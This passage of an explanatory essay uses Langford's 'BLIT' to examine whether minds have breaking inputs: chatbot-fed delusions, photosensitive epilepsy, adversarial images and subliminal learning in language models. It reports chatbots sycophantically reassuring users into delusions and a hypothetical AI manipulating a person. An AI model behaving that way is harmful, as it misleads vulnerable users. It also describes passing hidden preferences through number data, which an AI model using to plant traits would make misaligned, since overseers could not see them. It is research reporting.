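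Kashmir Hill and Dylan Freedman described one case in *The New York Times* in August 2025. Allan Brooks, a recruiter from near Toronto with no history of mental illness, asked ChatGPT about the number pi. Over three weeks and about 300 hours of conversation, he came to believe that he had discovered a new kind of mathematics with world-changing uses. He asked ChatGPT for a reality check more than 50 times, and it kept reassuring him. He stopped believing this after he described the discovery to Google's Gemini chatbot, which told him it was very unlikely to be real.

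Pierre and colleagues (2025), in *"You're Not Crazy"*, describe a 26-year-old woman with no previous psychosis who needed hospital treatment after becoming convinced that she could communicate with her dead brother through a chatbot. The chatbot encouraged the idea. She was also taking prescription stimulants and had slept very little. She recovered on antipsychotic medication but relapsed three months later, after she had stopped taking it, resumed the stimulants and continued to use chatbots heavily.

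In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that about 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania in their messages, or about 560,000 of its 800 million weekly users at the time. OpenAI warned that such conversations are so rare that small changes in measurement could alter the figure a lot. The estimate also doesn't show whether ChatGPT caused the symptoms. According to the World Health Organization, schizophrenia alone affects roughly one person in 300, so OpenAI could have found a similar figure even if ChatGPT had no effect on anyone's mental health.

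Two studies from 2026 approach the question differently:

- Sharma and colleagues, in *Who's in Charge?*, analysed 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude. About 1 in 1,300 had a severe potential to distort the user's view of reality. This counts conversations, not people, and measures potential, not harm that anyone confirmed.
- Olsen and colleagues searched the records of nearly 54,000 psychiatric patients in Denmark and found 38 whose chatbot use had potentially harmful consequences, most often delusions. Clinicians do not routinely ask about chatbots, so the true number is probably higher.

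Psychiatrists disagree about whether chatbots cause such illness or only worsen it. People with psychosis have long built delusions around the technology of their time, such as radio and television, and someone who is becoming ill may talk to a chatbot for hours because of the illness. But chatbots, unlike radio and television, reply to the user, and they are known to tend towards sycophancy, or telling users what they want to hear. Søren Dinesen Østergaard, a Danish psychiatrist, suggested as early as 2023 that chatbots might fuel delusions in people prone to psychosis.

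*Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra et al., 2026) models a user who updates beliefs perfectly in line with the evidence. Even this user could become confident of something false when a chatbot kept choosing agreeable replies. Neither restricting the chatbot to true statements nor warning the user about sycophancy removed the problem. The model shows that a spiral does not require mental illness, but it does not measure how often spirals happen without it. There is stronger clinical evidence that chatbots worsen existing vulnerabilities than that they make healthy people ill, and the woman's stimulants and lack of sleep show how hard it is to isolate one cause.

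The policemen in "BLIT" die at a glance, whereas Brooks's delusion took weeks to form. He helped to form it, since each of ChatGPT's replies responded to something he had written. A second opinion was enough to end it. Hill and Freedman went through his whole chat history, including more than a million words from ChatGPT, and did not come to share his belief.

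## The view that every mind has inputs that break it: evidence from people and machines

A delusion like Brooks's needs someone to take part in it. The third view that people draw from Langford is that every mind, human or artificial, has an input that will make it fail without any cooperation, whatever its owner believes or wants.

The argument starts from the fact that any mind meets only a small fraction of possible inputs. A colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels consists of 150,528 numbers, one each for the red, green and blue in every pixel. Each number can take 256 values, so there are about 10^362,500 possible pictures. Someone who saw ten new ones every second for 80 years would see about 25 billion. Evolution and experience have therefore shaped human vision on a tiny, unrepresentative sample of possible pictures, and nothing guarantees that it copes with the rest.

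In *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023) test altered images on people. They cite a theoretical argument of this kind by Ford and colleagues about classifiers, which are systems that sort inputs into categories. If a classifier takes in very many values at once and sometimes makes mistakes on ordinary noisy or varied inputs, it will also have adversarial inputs. People sometimes misidentify things, so they probably have adversarial inputs too.

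But this argument is about mistakes. Someone who mistakes a cat for a dog can still see, while Langford's Parrot stops the brain altogether. Evidence that every mind makes mistakes is easy to find, but it does little to show that every mind has an input that would stop it.

### Gödel and Turing

Langford's fiction bridges that gap with mathematics. In Ansible's version of *comp.basilisk FAQ*, Berryman treats the mind as a formal, deterministic system and uses "a variant of Gödel's Theorem" to argue that thoughts the mind is incapable of thinking can crash it, though no real version of the theorem implies this.

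The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems* sets out the theorem that Langford found in Hofstadter's book. It also sets out a second theorem, that a consistent system rich enough for arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency. To prove the first theorem, Gödel took such a system, F, and constructed a sentence G that amounts to "F does not prove G". If F proved G, then G would be false and F would be inconsistent. So a consistent F never proves G, and G is therefore true.

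A computer programmed to search for a proof of G in F will check one candidate after another, never finding a valid one, until somebody switches it off. The search does not damage the computer, and the logic students who read G every year learn something about F.

Alan Turing proved a related result in 1936, that no general method can tell, for every program and input, whether the program will eventually stop. If such a method, H, existed, someone could write a program D that reads the text of any program and uses H to predict whether that program would stop when given its own text. D then runs forever if H predicts that the program stops, and stops if H predicts that it runs forever. When D reads its own text, H's prediction is wrong either way, so H cannot exist. The proof does not require D to damage the computer that runs it.

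A weaker version of Langford's idea holds for machines that run any program they receive for as long as it takes, since some inputs will make them hang. But a time limit prevents this, and people would stop when they got bored or hungry. Some systems, such as a program that prints "0" whatever anyone types, have no input that breaks them. This program is hardly a mind, but it shows that logic alone cannot prove that every system has such an input. Gödel's theorem covers only consistent systems, and most people hold some beliefs that contradict each other.

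Hofstadter's record player breaks because it was built in a way that lets certain sounds shake it to pieces. Neurologists would have to determine whether brains have a comparable weakness.

### Photosensitive epilepsy

Some brains have inputs that break them. In December 1997, 685 Japanese children went to hospital after flashing scenes in an episode of *Pokémon*, and more people sought medical help that evening after news programmes replayed the clip. *International Guidelines for Photosensitive Epilepsy* (Jordan and Vanderheiden, 2024) cites an official report that over 10% of viewers had symptoms, including headaches and dizziness. According to *Case of convulsive seizure developing during electroretinographic recordings*, 76% of those who had seizures had never had one before, so most of them had no reason to look away.

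About one person in 4,000 has photosensitive epilepsy. A seizure can start when flashing light or certain patterns make enough neurons in the visual cortex fire together in rhythm. Most brains have mechanisms that stop this synchrony from spreading, but these may be impaired in photosensitive people.

A seizure triggered by flashing images is the closest real thing to a basilisk. The victim doesn't have to understand or believe anything, and may react too slowly to prevent it. Jordan and Vanderheiden point out that people take at least 160 milliseconds to react to what they see, and nine frames of a fast video may go by in that time. They also mention a report of someone whose brain could respond to just imagining flashes, much like what happens to Robbo in his cell.

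But only about one person in 4,000 has photosensitive epilepsy. The seizures depend on an unusual excitability in some human brains, as Bostrom's category of neuropsychological hazard would suggest, and not on anything paradoxical in the pictures. The condition shows that some people have an input that breaks them, but it is poor evidence that everybody does.

Real defences are also much less disruptive than Langford's, and nobody has had to give up colour television. Jordan and Vanderheiden cite a model estimating that, of the people who would react to the strongest flicker on a large television, only 0.1% would remain at risk if programmes followed the British guidelines of 2001. TikTok screens uploaded videos automatically, and Apple's devices can dim flashing lights. Gómez-Galán, Marchese and Vetri (2026) note in *Pediatric epilepsy in the screen society* that gaps remain, since short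 videos, virtual reality headsets and LED-covered buildings produce stimuli that no broadcasting code was written to address. They add that well-meant restrictions can single out a photosensitive child, who then has to avoid a danger that other people created.

People have also used flashing images as weapons. In 2008, attackers posted them on the Epilepsy Foundation's forums. Later, trolls flooded the Epilepsy Society's online profile with them while Zach, an eight-year-old with epilepsy, was raising money for the society. The European Audiovisual Observatory reports that Zach was unharmed but that others had seizures.

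Britain responded with "Zach's law", section 183 of the *Online Safety Act 2023*, which came into force on 31 January 2024. It makes it an offence to send flashing images electronically, or show them to someone on a device, with the intention of harming a person with epilepsy. "Harm" means a seizure, alarm or distress, and the maximum sentence is five years in prison. The Week's *Cyberflashing, fake news and the new crimes in the Online Safety Act* calls Britain the first country to criminalise this. Robbo's police had no such law and no safe way to examine the stencil, whereas most police officers can watch a flashing image without risk, and software can analyse it for them.

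### How invisible changes add up

People discovered the danger of flashing lights by accident, but researchers can deliberately search for dangerous inputs to an artificial neural network because they can read its weights, the numbers that determine how it responds.

Suppose a simple program tells cats from dogs by multiplying each of a picture's 150,528 pixel values, which run from 0 to 1, by a weight and adding up the results. A positive total means "dog" and a negative one means "cat". Some weights are positive and some negative, and their average size, ignoring sign, is 0.01.

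Now change every value by 2/255, which is two steps on the usual brightness scale. Raise the value where the weight is positive and lower it where the weight is negative, so that every change pushes the total upwards. The total rises by

150,528 × 0.01 × 2/255 ≈ 11.8

although no single change is visible. Suppose the original total was −5, which under the standard conversion to probabilities makes the picture 99.3% likely to be a cat. The new total is 6.8, and the program now gives a 99.9% probability that it is a dog.

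Random changes of the same size would mostly cancel out, typically moving the total by only about 0.03 if all the weights were similar in size. This is why a program can cope well with ordinary noise and still fail on a picture that someone has altered on purpose.

Real networks are not linear like this program, but many behave almost linearly over such small distances. Ian Goodfellow, Jonathon Shlens and Christian Szegedy proposed this explanation in 2014. In their best-known example, a network labels a panda as a gibbon after an alteration too faint for an ordinary image file to store.

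The network gives a confident wrong answer and then processes the next picture normally. That could be dangerous for someone relying on it to recognise a stop sign, but it is a different kind of failure from the crash in "BLIT".

### Training on adversarial inputs

The standard defence is adversarial training, in which developers generate altered pictures throughout training and teach the network to label them correctly. The children's practice with the Trembler in "Different Kinds of Darkness" is similar.

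This training helps a lot but doesn't give full protection. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (Reznik, Sipper and colleagues, 2026) examined four of the best networks trained in this way. The strongest, Swin-L, correctly labelled 79.7% of a set of unaltered photographs, but only 62.3% under a standard battery of attacks that changed each value by at most 4/255. The attacks spoiled more than a fifth of its correct answers, though an ordinary network would have got almost none right.

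Adversarial training also tends to make networks slightly worse at labelling unaltered pictures. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) describes this as a common trade-off, and its own method improves resistance to attack but modestly reduces accuracy on unaltered pictures.

Even a network that resists small changes may not classify images as people do. Reznik and colleagues used an image generator to make 1,008 pictures on which two of the four networks disagreed, and asked 60 people to choose between the two networks' labels. Each network matched people's answers about half the time. The two networks' average had to be about 50%, because exactly one of them matched each answer. More useful evidence comes from 17 other robust networks that played no part in making the pictures. Their labels matched individual participants' choices 67.3% of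 the time on average, while participants agreed with each other 81.3% of the time.

### Altered images and people

Researchers can't read the weights of a human brain, so they alter pictures to fool several neural networks at once and then show the pictures to people. They hope the effect will carry over, as it often does from one network to another.

In *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018) altered pictures using ten neural networks, each with an added layer that imitates the blurring in a human eye. Thirty-eight people saw each picture for about 63 milliseconds and had to choose between two labels, such as "cat" and "dog". The alterations changed pixel values by up to 32 steps out of 255, which was visible but generally not enough to change how an unhurried viewer would classify the picture.

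As a control, the researchers turned some of the alterations upside down before adding them, so that they were just as strong but no longer matched the picture. People made more mistakes when the alterations were the right way up. Veerabadran and colleagues, who report what appear to be the same data, estimate the difference at 4 to 9 percentage points. In another condition, people chose between two incorrect labels. Those who saw an aeroplane altered towards "dog", for instance, were more likely to choose "dog" than "cat".

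Veerabadran and colleagues then removed the time limit and used much smaller alterations, of 2 to 16 steps. In one experiment, 389 people looked at two versions of the same picture for as long as they liked. Both might show an omelette, with one version altered towards "cat" and the other towards something else. The participants had to say which looked more like a cat.

With alterations of 2 steps, people chose the version altered towards the subject of the question, such as "cat", on 52% of trials, where guessing would give 50%. A network that had not helped to make the pictures chose it on 85.3%. The effect on people grew with the size of the alteration, but averaged only about 5 to 7 points above chance. The question was also an odd one, and when people had to label a single picture instead, such as one of an omelette, they made few mistakes even at 16 steps.

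Researchers disagree about how similarly people and neural networks respond to adversarial images. *Humans can decipher adversarial images* found that people could often predict which labels machines would give to images that looked like television static or collages. *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* found that this agreement was weak, and that much of it came from educated guesses based on features such as colour. Such guesses are less likely to explain agreement when pixel values change by only 2 steps out of 255.

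Larger alterations can have much larger effects. In *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023) used adversarially trained networks to design the alterations. The largest would change each value by about 20 steps if spread evenly over the picture. People saw each picture for 200 milliseconds and chose from nine animal categories. About 90% of their answers no longer matched the original animal. When the researchers aimed for a particular category, people chose it about 60% of the time, against 11% by chance. Alterations of the same overall size from ordinary networks barely affected people.

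These results make human vision look far less stable than the 52% figure does. But a picture of a dog with enough added frog features is partly a picture of a frog, so someone who answers "frog" may not be mistaken. *Synthesizing Images on Perceptual Boundaries of ANNs* (2025) uses similarly ambiguous pictures of digits, drawn from the borders between a network's categories, and its 246 participants often disagreed with one another about them.

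*Noninvasive precision modulation of high-level neural population activity via natural vision perturbations* (Gaziv, Goulding and colleagues, 2025) describes the most basilisk-like experiment, which used three macaques. The researchers recorded from small groups of neurons while the monkeys looked at ordinary pictures. Overnight, the researchers fitted a computer model to the recordings and used it to design alterations that would excite particular neurons. The next day they showed the monkeys the altered pictures, most of which looked nearly the same as the originals. At one site, the altered pictures produced an average of 514 electrical spikes a second, compared with between 54 and 294 for ordinary pictures.

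A barely visible change can therefore push part of a healthy visual system well beyond its normal range. The researchers report no seizures or other breakdowns, but they were trying to excite only a few neurons, whereas a photosensitive seizure requires many neurons to fire together. They did not test whether the same technique could cause this in a healthy brain, and such a test would be hard to justify.

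One co-author of both the 2018 and 2023 studies worries more about persuasion than about collapse. In *Adversarial Examples Transfer from Machines to Humans*, a talk published by the AI safety organisation FAR.AI, the speaker imagines an AI generating video, sound and text live for one person, based on a record of everything that person has done online. The speaker expects that the person would end up addicted, outraged or buying whatever soda the AI chose. Such an effect would be far larger than a two-point shift in people's choice of which omelette looks more like a cat. It would also be closer to the chatbot-fed delusions than to the Parrot, because the system would keep adjusting to the person's responses.

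### Numbers that pass on a preference

Language models provide a stranger case, in which the harmful-looking part of the input is nowhere to be found. Alex Cloud and colleagues described it in 2025 and named it subliminal learning. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, repeated the experiment as follows:

1. They instructed one model, the teacher, to love a certain animal, and then had it continue lists of random three-digit numbers.
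2. They threw out every answer that contained anything except numbers and separators.
3. They trained a second copy of the original model, the student, on 10,000 of the remaining answers.
4. They asked the student about its favourite animal.

In one version the animal was a wolf. The student model mentioned wolves in 8.9% of its answers before training and in as many as 50.4% afterwards. Its training numbers mean nothing to a person. In the SCP tagging guide's terms, this would be a memetic effect, since it reached a model that never received the original instruction to love wolves.

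The trick works best when teacher and student start from the same weights. Training the student to imitate the teacher's numbers nudges its weights towards the teacher's, and in two models that began as copies, the weights that influence the numbers can also influence which animals the model prefers. *Subliminal Learning in Vision-Language Models* (2026) extends the finding to models that process pictures, and reports that the effect is sensitive to shared starting weights, the choice of model and the training method.

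The effect is also fragile. The student reaches the wolf figure of 50.4% when its test includes the same standing instruction as its training, a line telling it that it is Qwen, a helpful assistant. Without that line, the figure falls to 12.9%. Nief and colleagues found that the effect disappears when they retrain all of a model's weights instead of using LoRA, which trains only a small add-on. *Subliminal Steering* (2026) reports that transfer does not require LoRA. Both findings could be right, because *Subliminal Steering* biases its teachers with a stronger method than a written instruction.

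Subliminal learning changes a model through training, which repeatedly adjusts its weights over thousands of examples. Reading the same numbers in a conversation does not change the model's weights.
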